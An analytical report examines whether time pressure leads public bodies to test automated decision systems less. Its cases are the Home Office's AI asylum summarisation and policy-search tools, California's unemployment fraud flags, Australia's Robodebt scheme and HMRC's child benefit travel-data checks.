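# Does operational urgency lower the evaluation bar for automated decision systems?

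## What urgency and an evaluation bar are, and how one could affect the other

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or materially shapes decisions about people, with or without a human signing off. Public bodies use such systems to check benefit claims, sort visa applications and estimate which defendants will reoffend, and they often launch them when time is short. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials of two AI tools for asylum caseworkers and states that further evaluation "would be required for a full roll-out". By November, every asylum decision-maker could use one of the tools, as Home Office minister Norris (2025) told Parliament in *Asylum*. The question is whether a reason to hurry makes an organisation accept less proof that a system works, and whether people are harmed as a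 result. The same question arises in welfare offices, courts and hospitals, and at the companies that train AI models.

### Which systems count

Under most definitions, software can count as an automated decision system without making the final decision. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) describes six roles for software, ranging from summarising information so that a human can choose between options to making a decision and carrying it out alone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a score, a recommendation or even a summary given to an officer. Summaries are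 the contested case because they look like clerical help but can omit information that the officer may never read.

Governments disagree more about simple software. Canada exempts plain calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18 written into a regulation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) goes further in M-25-21, its April 2025 memo on AI in federal agencies, and exempts every system that runs only on rules written by humans. The memo would not cover a program that estimates a debt by fixed formula and sends the bill. This report includes such systems because Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly told thousands of people they had been overpaid benefits, matched records and was far simpler than modern AI (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022, *Automating Public Services*).

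### What a deployer can ask for before launch

Pre-deployment evaluation means any check made before live use, such as an accuracy test, a legal review, an equality assessment, or a pilot. A pilot is a limited trial on real cases before general use, and rollout means extending the system from there to all the cases or staff it is meant for. A pilot tests the system while affecting real decisions about people's claims, so governments can reasonably treat pilots differently. The Government of Canada treats a pilot as live use if its outputs feed into decisions about real clients, so the department must meet the directive's requirements first. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where it can.

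The evaluation bar is the amount and quality of evidence that a deployer requires before it allows live use. It should vary with the stakes. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that decisions where errors have worse consequences need a higher standard of validation. The Canadian directive follows this principle by sorting systems into four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent ones. Systems at the lowest level need no outside expert review, while those at the highest need review by at least two outside experts and the Treasury Board's approval to launch. A light check on a low-stakes tool therefore doesn't show that the bar was lowered. The bar has dropped only if the deployer required less evidence than it would have with more time, for the same system and the same stakes.

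A full evaluation of a high-stakes system has six parts. The list below combines American and Canadian rules with British guidance.

The deployer measures accuracy on cases like those the system will handle. OMB wants tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and it tells agencies to run cases through the system and study the outputs when a vendor keeps the model secret. If developers built the model on one hospital's patients, someone should also test it on another's, which is called external validation. A single accuracy figure can be very misleading. If 100 of 10,000 claimants are cheating, and a fraud detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the cheats and 95 percent of the honest claimants, it catches 95 cheats but also flags 495 honest claimants. About five of every six flags are therefore wrong, and these are called false positives.

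Error rates by group come next, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. A test on 300 people that includes only nine from one ethnic group provides almost no information about the error rate for that group. Lawyers then have to establish whether the system is lawful, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants them consulted from the concept stage, when the design is still easy to change.

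The fourth part is a pilot with a comparison group. An accuracy test shows whether the outputs are right, but not what happens to decisions once staff start relying on them. To find that out, the evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the system, which *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the British Treasury's evaluation handbook, calls the counterfactual. Under the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, evaluators should look first for a way to run an experiment, for example by drawing lots for which staff get the tool early. This need not take much time. If the tool is going to reach offices in stages anyway, the evaluator can run a trial by choosing the order at random.

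The last two items are a plan for appeals, so that the first person the system wrongs can challenge the decision, and a stopping rule, which is a result, fixed in advance, that ends the project or sends it back for repair. Voisey and colleagues ask teams to agree on their decision criteria before testing begins, partly because people who have built something tend to give early good news more weight than mixed or bad news.

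Human sign-off is deliberately left off the list. Green points to evidence that people often defer to automated advice without noticing. It is also odd to ask staff to catch a system's mistakes when agencies tend to adopt such systems because they predict better than those staff. A human check may still help, but an agency that relies on one should have evidence that it works.

The written bar is also not always the one applied. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes the American requirements, which have Biden and Trump administration versions, as practices that an agency must have in place before it uses AI. Under memorandum M-25-21, agencies had a year to put them in place for existing high-impact systems or stop using those systems. When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, asked 28 agencies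 what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others were still finishing or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it may also be a way to avoid the tests.

### Four kinds of time pressure

Operational urgency is pressure to launch by a certain time because waiting does visible harm. It takes four forms, which differ in who sets the deadline, whether the pressure ever ends, and who is harmed by delay.

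| Form | Who or what sets the clock | Does it end? | Who bears the cost of waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog: a queue of undecided cases | New cases arriving faster than staff can decide them | When the queue clears, which can take years | People in the queue, and the body that supports them meanwhile |
| Crisis: a sudden event such as an epidemic | The event | Usually, on a date nobody knows | The public, sometimes with their lives |
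| Political deadline: a date fixed by government, budget or law | A minister, a legislature or a court | On the date, unless whoever set it moves it | Often the officials and politicians who promised |
| Competitive pressure: a rival who may launch first | The rival | Rarely, since each launch starts the next race | The company and its investors first |

Real cases mix these kinds of urgency. A backlog becomes a political deadline once a minister promises to clear it by Christmas. The differences still affect what one should expect, since a minister can move a deadline set by a minister but nobody can postpone an epidemic. Similarly, a promise to test properly "once things calm down" has some value in a temporary crisis, but very little if the urgency comes from a race that has no end.

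Urgency could lower the bar, sometimes rightly, by raising the cost of waiting for a test. Suppose delay costs *c* a week, a test takes *t* weeks, *p* is the chance that the test uncovers a serious fault, and *H* is the harm that fixing the fault would avoid. The test is worth the wait if *p* × *H* is larger than *c* × *t*. If delay costs £1 million a week, the test takes eight weeks, and there is a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would do £60 million of damage, testing costs £8 million and saves £12 million on average. If delay costs £2 million a week instead, testing costs £16 million, which is more than it saves on average, so it is reasonable to skip the test.

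A problem arises when one party pays for the delay and others bear much of the damage. Suppose again that delay costs £1 million a week, but that the deployer pays all of it while three quarters of the damage would fall on claimants. The deployer can then expect to save itself only £3 million by running a test that costs it £8 million. If it counts only its own losses, it will skip a test that was worth running overall. This should happen most often under political deadlines and competitive pressure, where the deployer feels the delay directly, though the cases may not support that prediction.

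Urgency can also lower the bar without anyone weighing the trade-offs. The UK government warns that because digital tools can go live quickly, evaluators have less time to design a study before rollout. They may fail to collect baseline data on how things stood beforehand, some of which can't be reconstructed later. The rules may also allow exceptions. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a required test that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver must be in writing, OMB must be notified within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary, so there is a record of who lowered the bar.

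### Five ways a bar can fall

Skipping a test is only the most obvious way to ask for less evidence. There are five, each shown here with an invented example.

1. The deployer skips the test. *A city switches on a tenant-screening score the day it signs the contract.*
2. The deployer shortens or shrinks it. *A ministry plans to try a system on 300 cases and stops at 30.*
3. The deployer runs the test and overrides the result. *A fraud score flags one honest claimant in five, the agreed limit was one in fifty, and the director launches it anyway.*
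4. The deployer drops at rollout a safeguard that it used in the pilot. *A second officer rereads every refusal during the trial, and once the system is national no one has time to.*
5. The deployer postpones the proof until after launch. *An agency goes live in March and books its bias audit for the autumn.*

A smaller test gives weaker evidence of a low error rate, though it may still look respectable in a press release. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. With 30 cases and no errors, it could still be nearly 10 percent. Overriding is harder to spot, because anyone who only counts tests will find that the deployer ran one. Dropping a safeguard is worse in one respect, because the pilot measured the software and the second officer together, so its good result never applied to the software alone.

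Checking a system after launch is good practice. OMB requires continued monitoring on top of testing beforehand, and many agencies also use dip samples, which are small numbers of live cases checked for quality. Postponing proof lowers the bar when the later check replaces the earlier one. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* closed one such gap by requiring departments to publish both the impact assessment and the findings of the expert review before a system launches.

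Failures that become public are often discovered late. Redden and colleagues collected 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned automated decision systems. In 31 cases the system was already in use, nine ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums in advance. Government reviews or legal challenges played a part in 18 of the 31 cases where the system was already in use. The collection undercounts systems dropped after a pilot, because these seldom make the news, and it does not record whether anyone was under time pressure.

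Doing the same test faster does not lower the evaluation bar. A trial that needs 2,000 cases might take twelve weeks in one office but three weeks in four. The evidence is as good if the cases are as varied, the pass mark is the same and a bad result can still stop the launch. The UK government recommends rapid methods for early stages, with researchers analysing data while they are still collecting it, and notes that evaluators used these methods on emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even a very short trial can reveal many problems. Voisey and colleagues describe a British plan to keep prisoners in workshops for a full working day, which officials tried for one week in a single workshop. Lunch came at the wrong time, there were too few escorts, and some prisoners struggled to get to medical appointments without missing work. None of this had come up in planning, and the team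 spent the next three months fixing the problems. But a week could not have shown whether the longer day reduced reoffending, because some outcomes take months to appear, even with extra staff.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that urgency leads to bad automated decisions are usually making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that urgent systems were tested less. Checking it requires records of how many cases were tested, for how long, and against what plan. It also requires a comparison with the same agency's less urgent systems, because light testing is weak evidence of an effect of urgency if the agency tests everything lightly.

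Another claim is that urgency caused the inadequate testing. An agency may also test too little because it has no statisticians, its vendor won't give it access to the model, no law requires testing, or its managers trust a human to catch the errors. All of these can be present during a rush, but they would exist without one. Useful evidence that urgency was the cause would be a document showing that someone cut testing to meet a deadline, or a similar agency that had more time and tested more.

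The last claim is that the missing test would have prevented the harm. This is the hardest claim to establish, though it is the easiest to assume. The test would have had to be able to find the fault, and an accuracy check will not reveal that a scheme is unlawful. Someone would then have had to act on the result. Green adds that some uses, such as police facial recognition, may be unjust even when the software is accurate, so a system can pass every accuracy test and still cause harm.

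## Backlogs: asylum claims in Britain and unemployment claims in California

The Home Office published the results of a pilot before it launched either of its AI tools for asylum caseworkers, so we can compare what it tested with what it later deployed. Its backlog also gave it an obvious reason to hurry. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, counts 97,787 cases waiting for an initial decision at the end of 2023 and about 58,500 in October 2025. The department aimed to reduce the number to below 50,000 by September 2025, moved the deadline to December, and met the target in November.

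Meanwhile, the quality of decisions fell. The Home Office grades a sample of its asylum decisions from 1 to 5 and wants at least 75 percent of them to score 1 or 2. Inspectors calculated that 54 percent did so in the year to October 2025, though the department's own figure was 62 percent. The department had met the target in some quarters of 2019 and 2020. In July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting the quality target, managers raised productivity targets. About 84 percent of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey thought senior managers put quantity first.

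The pressure had already weakened the checks on new staff. In 2023 the Home Office quickly hired more than 800 decision-makers without assessing them against the skills the job requires. It never reviewed those hiring campaigns, and staff told inspectors this was because of the pressure to increase numbers. This is fairly direct evidence that a backlog can make an agency check less, but it concerns staff rather than software.

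### What the two tools do

An asylum claim usually depends on a long interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a short summary of that transcript. A decision-maker can use the summary to learn about a case or to recall it after a gap. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises the relevant Home Office policy notes when a caseworker asks about conditions in a country.

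Neither tool recommends a decision, and the Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full policy note before relying on it. But *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, points out that both tools write new text, so they can leave out or reframe facts that matter. Suppose a claimant mentions on page 31 that the police arrested her brother first. If the summary omits the arrest, her account of why she fled may look thin. She is unlikely to catch the mistake, because the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the tools.

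### A pilot in which specialists read every summary

The Home Office tried the summarisation tool in two decision-making units during two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. It picked the units because they were available, so they may not resemble other units. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

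Users spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants logged the cases themselves, so the figure depends on their keeping honest and accurate records. Reviewers graded a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar share passed, but the Home Office did not publish the sample size. It acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all the groups that equality law protects.

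The survey evidence is even thinner. After the first phase, 26 people replied (43 percent). After the second, only six did (13 percent), and the evaluators discarded their answers. So the 23 percent of users reported as not fully confident in the summaries were about six of the 26. Only 11 people, or 42 percent, thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some users complained that it didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left those references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

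The search tool had a somewhat better trial between October and December 2024, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30 in two other units. The users logged 270 cases and the comparison group logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The survey had a 78 percent response rate. Much of the evidence on accuracy came from users, who reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries, but a caseworker who has never read the full policy note may not notice what an answer leaves out.

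In the summarisation pilot, technical specialists, who are senior caseworkers responsible for quality, read every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The finding that the tool did not affect decision quality therefore applies to the software combined with the specialists' review. Nobody measured how relying on the removed summaries would have affected decisions.

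The evaluators recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely in the early stages, including checking whether its effects differed between groups of claimants. They also recommended a full evaluation on a larger scale after deployment. The call for further evaluation at the front of the document reads like a condition for launching, but the detailed recommendations are weaker and left the Home Office free to launch before collecting the larger body of evidence.

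### The rollouts

The search tool reached all decision-making units in July 2025, about seven months after its pilot ended. Tuckett's inspectors found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. Managers blamed low awareness of the tool on a clash with the launch of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The Home Office does not allow Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found that some staff had used it and ChatGPT for those purposes.

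The same inspection included a survey of decision-makers that summer. Of the 252 who answered the questions on AI, 95 had used the search tool and only six had used the summarisation tool. Among the 138 who gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 72 agreed that they were. That is a weak endorsement, but the question also covered unapproved tools, and the search tool had only just been introduced.

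The summarisation tool took much longer. The Home Office had meant to launch it in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), but launched it on 27 April. On 10 April an MP had asked about the error rates of both tools. Norris, the Home Office minister, answered ten days later with the figures from the 2024 pilot, and added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. That counts in the department's favour, but it doesn't mean the pilot's results apply to a tool running without the specialists.

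The plan for checking the live tool was still unfinished on launch day. Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the search tool and that the same approach for the summarisation tool "is being set out". In August Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed that testing of the search tool had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

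The Home Office's main defence is that a person still decides. Norris stressed that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document a claimant submitted. If they do read everything, a bad summary should do little damage. But the tool's selling point is that staff spend a third less time on the transcript. They may save some of that time by finding their way around it faster, as users said in interviews, and some by reading less of it, which is more likely when managers have just raised the targets. Before the rollout, Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister, warned in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* that AI can never replace reading all the documents.

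Tuckett had also warned the Home Secretary about quality. His report, sent to her on 5 March 2026, more than seven weeks before the launch, described quality as the "poor relation" of productivity and suggested that staff lacked the time and training to do the job well. Those staff were now the main protection against a faulty summary.

### What 45 failures in 203 can tell us

Home Office experts checked 203 of the live summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22 percent) failed a first assessment. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, made the figures public. It drew on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and responses to freedom of information requests.

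If the experts picked the 203 summaries at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17 to 28 percent. The Home Office did not publish how many summaries specialists read in the pilot, but if the 334 logged cases were the 91 percent that remained, specialists read about 367. The interval for the pilot's 9 percent failure rate is then roughly 6.5 to 12.5 percent. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

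They may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Open Rights Group acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what counted as a failure in 2026, and a stricter marking scheme would produce more failures from equally good summaries. The live tool also handled cases from every unit, and those cases may have been harder. If the experts chose summaries that someone had already complained about, the sample would make the tool look worse than it was.

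In a second stage of checking, 30 of 56 summaries failed. The overall failure rate depends on how those 56 relate to the 45 failures from the first stage. If the second stage was a recheck of doubtful cases that settled the final verdict, 30 of the 203 summaries failed, or 15 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 20 percent that overlaps the pilot's. If the 56 had all passed the first stage, there were 75 failures, or 37 percent. Open Rights Group gives both 22 and 15 percent and treats each as significantly higher than the pilot's figure, which is too confident for the 15 percent. Still, there is no evidence in the sample that the Home Office had fixed the errors found in 2024, the one thing its evaluators wanted done before a full rollout.

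The group's figure that experts checked just 0.3 percent of summaries comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate looks high, because fewer than 50,000 cases were waiting for a decision in November 2025 and the tool was live for only about three months of the period. New claims kept arriving, so 70,000 is possible, but if the true number was 20,000, experts checked 1 percent.

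How much this matters depends on what the checks were for. A random sample of 203 cases gives about as good an estimate of the error rate whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But either percentage gives claimants little protection, because at least 99 in every 100 summaries reached a caseworker without a specialist having read them. In the pilot, none did. The Home Office aims to check 2 percent of ordinary asylum decisions, so on either estimate it checked the new tool's summaries less often than its staff's routine decisions.

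Outsiders can't resolve most of these questions. The Home Office refused to give Open Rights Group the instructions that control the summarisation tool, or details of staff training and quality testing, and it released its data protection assessments with parts blacked out. Another person asked for information about the evaluation of the pilot and appealed when the department refused. The Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the department could withhold the information under exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence. The public therefore can't tell whether the department did further testing. As of late October 2026, the Home Office had published no evaluation of the rollout, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

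No one independent has inspected the tools either. Tuckett wrote only one paragraph about AI, and his fieldwork ended before the summarisation tool launched. Open Rights Group has called for a dedicated inspection. The inspectorate, ICIBI, plans new inspections in 2026–27 of how the immigration system learns lessons and of the Home Office's reviews before appeals. Either inspection could reveal harm from bad summaries if inspectors compare the summaries with the transcripts.

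### The Home Office had time for another test

The summarisation tool launched almost exactly a year after the pilot's publication on 29 April 2025. Each phase of the pilot had taken eight weeks, so the department had time to run several more, and the delay from January to late April alone was long enough for one. A shortage of time therefore can't fully explain the missing evaluation.

When the summarisation tool went live, the queue had also been below the Home Office's target for five months. If urgency alone set the evaluation bar, the tool should have had a more demanding test than the search tool, which launched while the queue was longer. Instead, it launched on the evidence of the original pilot, without the pilot's safeguard.

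There are other explanations. The evaluators had recommended a full study only after deployment, and no outside body could delay the launch until one was done. Ministers believed, or at least said, that human decision-makers would catch the errors. The specialists who would have checked more summaries were also needed for other work. The backlog may have contributed to this shortage, because an agency that has spent years pursuing output may be reluctant to take experienced people off casework even when there is time. Tuckett's findings make this plausible, but no document shows that anyone cancelled a test of the summarisation tool to save time.

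There is also little sign so far of the promised speed. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. The slowdown can't be attributed to the tool, since a shorter queue leaves fewer cases to decide and many other things changed. But the figures weaken the argument that launching early served claimants better than another eight-week trial would have.

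Of the five ways to lower the evaluation bar, the clearest here is dropping a safeguard at rollout. Specialists read every summary in the pilot and at most about one in a hundred afterwards. The Home Office also postponed proof by launching the summary tool before deciding how to evaluate it in live use. It did test the tool first, in a pilot that was more careful than many. The pilot had a comparison group, and the published results included unflattering ones. The search tool is a milder case. It had a reasonable pilot and several months of expert testing after launch, but that testing stopped and the department hasn't published the results.

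### California stops 1.1 million claims

California's Employment Development Department, which pays the state's unemployment benefits, faced a much larger emergency. The COVID-19 pandemic put millions of people out of work in 2020, and the department fell far behind on their claims while criminals applied for benefits with stolen identities. Around the end of the year, the department stopped about 1.1 million claims after a vendor screened them for signs of fraud. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

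On those figures, roughly 55 percent of the flags were false positives. A screening tool with that rate can be useful if a flag leads only to a quick look at the file. But the department stopped payments on flagged claims, often to people with no other income, so it needed much stronger evidence before it acted.

The backlog put pressure on the department to pay people quickly, but fear of fraud was a reason to stop payments until someone had checked the claims. Stopping so many claims at once also made the backlog worse, because staff then had to separate honest claimants from criminals.

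Waiting would also have been expensive. If 500,000 fraudulent claims were each drawing $300 a week, a one-week test would have let $150 million go to criminals. But stopping all the claims would have kept $180 million a week from 600,000 honest claimants, many of whom needed it for rent and food. The department could instead have stopped the most suspicious claims at once and tested the rest.

Even a small, rough test would have shown that the flags were too unreliable to justify stopping every payment. If staff had investigated 100 flagged claims chosen at random, they could have expected to find about 55 honest claimants and would almost certainly have found at least 35.

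The 600,000 legitimate claims don't show whether the department checked a sample before it stopped payments. It may have skipped that test, or it may have found a similar error rate and stopped payments anyway. Much of the work of identifying legitimate claims came afterward, when honest claimants were already without their money.

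## Budget and political deadlines: Robodebt and later systems

In California, stopping payments and continuing them both did damage every week. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no comparable reason to rush. It pursued supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and a few months of testing would have cost claimants nothing and the government fairly little. But its designers wanted it in the 2015 budget and had to meet the budget deadline.

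### A bill for money nobody owed

Australians on benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on it. The tax office's figure for their pay covers a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a federal investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, describes how the scheme compared the two. The software divided a person's annual pay evenly across 26 fortnights and checked the average against what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, the department demanded money back.

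Suppose a woman works for the first six months of the year and earns A$13,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for six months and correctly reports no earnings. The software spreads her A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each one, including the 13 when she earned nothing. It therefore counts A$6,500 as undeclared income. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule for this example), each payment looks A$200 too high, and she gets a bill for A$2,600 although she owes nothing.

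To dispute the debt, she has to show when her job ended, perhaps with payslips from an employer she left five years ago. If she has moved and never sees the letter, the debt remains in place.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight. People on benefits are less likely than most to do so, since many claim because their work has stopped or become irregular. The errors also tend to disadvantage them, because they usually claim in the fortnights when they earn least.

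### Fifteen weeks from draft to approval

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which a new government set up in 2022, heard from staff about how quickly the idea became policy. Tenille Collins, a former director at Human Services, testified that her team was still working out a process to test around 8 December 2014. Two days later there was a draft policy proposal, which she called "highly unusual". The New Daily's *Set up of robodebt was rushed, royal commission hears* reports that she described a strong push across the department to find savings, and that she feared at the time that "we might be overlooking things that were important". She had not considered whether the scheme was legal.

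On 12 February 2015 the department sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, who authorised further work eight days later. The cabinet committee that settles the budget approved it on 25 March, fifteen weeks after the December draft. Robodebt was part of a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", which was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, so ministers can't have had long to think about it.

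The Royal Commission dates the start of the pilot to April 2015, so the results could not have informed the committee's earlier decision. Staff began running a version by hand in July 2015, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*, and the online platform opened in September 2016.

A pilot of this scheme could have revealed the fault only if staff had collected payslips or rung employers for a sample of cases, then compared real fortnightly pay with the average. A pilot that counted only letters, replies and debts would have missed the fault and recorded the A$2,600 false bill in the example as savings.

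The department had made that comparison for years. Collins told the inquiry that it had used averaging before, but had done more checks with employers before sending notices about possible debts. Under the new scheme, "we weren't even going to attempt to go to employers". An average that had once been a reason to investigate now counted as proof unless the claimant could show otherwise.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes accepted that haste played a part in Robodebt. In her preface, quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, she calls it remarkable "how rushed its implementation was". In the same sentence, she also criticises the lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal. The timetable explains that lack of interest much less well.

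### The advice that cabinet never saw

In 2014, before the scheme reached cabinet, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security law. The department's position was that Parliament would have to change the law first. The Royal Commission found that the cabinet paper disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

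The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the submission. It reached the same conclusion about Serena Wilson, a senior official who misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial.

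The legal review took place in time, but the ministers with the authority to override its result never saw it. Of the five ways to lower an evaluation bar, this is closest to running a test and overriding the result. A budget deadline may have made officials more tempted to keep quiet, because a measure that needs a new law can stall in Parliament. But officials who want the savings have the same reason under any timetable.

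Checks after launch also failed. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme was consistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that Wilson had helped withhold the instructions behind the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. Those instructions would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme. The Ombudsman also received a newer, favourable legal opinion, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The consultancy PwC began a review in 2017 and nearly finished a draft, but never delivered a written report.

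The scheme resumed and ran until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, almost A$2,000 each. Bill Shorten, the minister who later took over the portfolio, put the number of victims at 433,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action, decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, and promised to repay what it had over-recovered. The scheme has been blamed for contributing to several suicides.

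### Would a better test have stopped Robodebt?

A competent accuracy test would have found the fault within weeks. Many recipients' earnings varied widely from one fortnight to the next, so checking a few dozen cases against payslips would almost certainly have turned up false debts. The department had time to do this, because almost eighteen months passed between the committee's approval and the online launch. A six-year limit on suing for old debts gave the department some reason to hurry with the earliest cases, but Parliament repealed the limit in 2016.

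It is less clear that anyone would have acted on a pilot's result. From the end of 2016 the department had thousands of real cases and loud public complaints, which together were better evidence than any pilot, yet it continued the scheme for almost three more years. Budget deadlines do not explain why it continued. The government had counted on the money and officials had a scheme to defend, so both had reasons to discount bad news with or without a deadline.

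Bad news in January 2015 might have been different, because nobody had yet promised the savings. Averaging was also inaccurate and unlawful for much the same reason. The law required the department to work out what a person had earned in particular fortnights, and an annual average can't do that. A test showing false debts would therefore have pointed towards the legal problem, even for someone who had never seen the 2014 advice. The obvious repair was to go back to collecting payslips and ringing employers, which would have been slow and expensive and would have used up much of the projected savings. (The Royal Commission considered those projections unreal anyway.)

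A longer pilot alone would probably not have prevented the scheme's failure. A rule requiring that cabinet see the legal advice would have had a better chance. The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any related legal advice. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind their savings estimates and test new schemes with recipients in mind. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's reforms to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman.

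### Child benefit: a check dropped between pilot and rollout

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, piloted its use of travel data to check child benefit claims before deciding to expand it, as the law required. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families and had long struggled to find claimants who moved abroad without telling it. In 2021 it saw that the Home Office's records of international travel might help. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what followed. The scheme counts as an automated decision system here because a data match selected whose payments staff suspended. HMRC itself, however, told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend a payment.

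Both departments knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who cancelled a trip. They covered only flights, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and received a list of 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. It removed 79 for reasons such as an existing enquiry. Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that the others were still working in Britain and removed 527 more. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

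HMRC dropped the payroll check before the rollout, after operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to do so at a workshop in May 2025. It had planned to use experienced investigators from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary staff. The payroll check takes judgement, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners to do at the start, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. In November 2025 a minister gave Parliament a simpler explanation, saying in a written answer that the check was left out "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

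The rollout began in August 2025, and by October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office's figures allow a comparison with the pilot.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then cleared by the payroll check | 0 | 5,327 |
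| Suspended, then confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Suspended, then confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |

Of the people whose payments HMRC suspended, 39 percent in the pilot and 59 percent in the rollout turned out to be eligible. Keeping the payroll check would have spared at least 5,327 families, more than a third of those whose payments were wrongly suspended.

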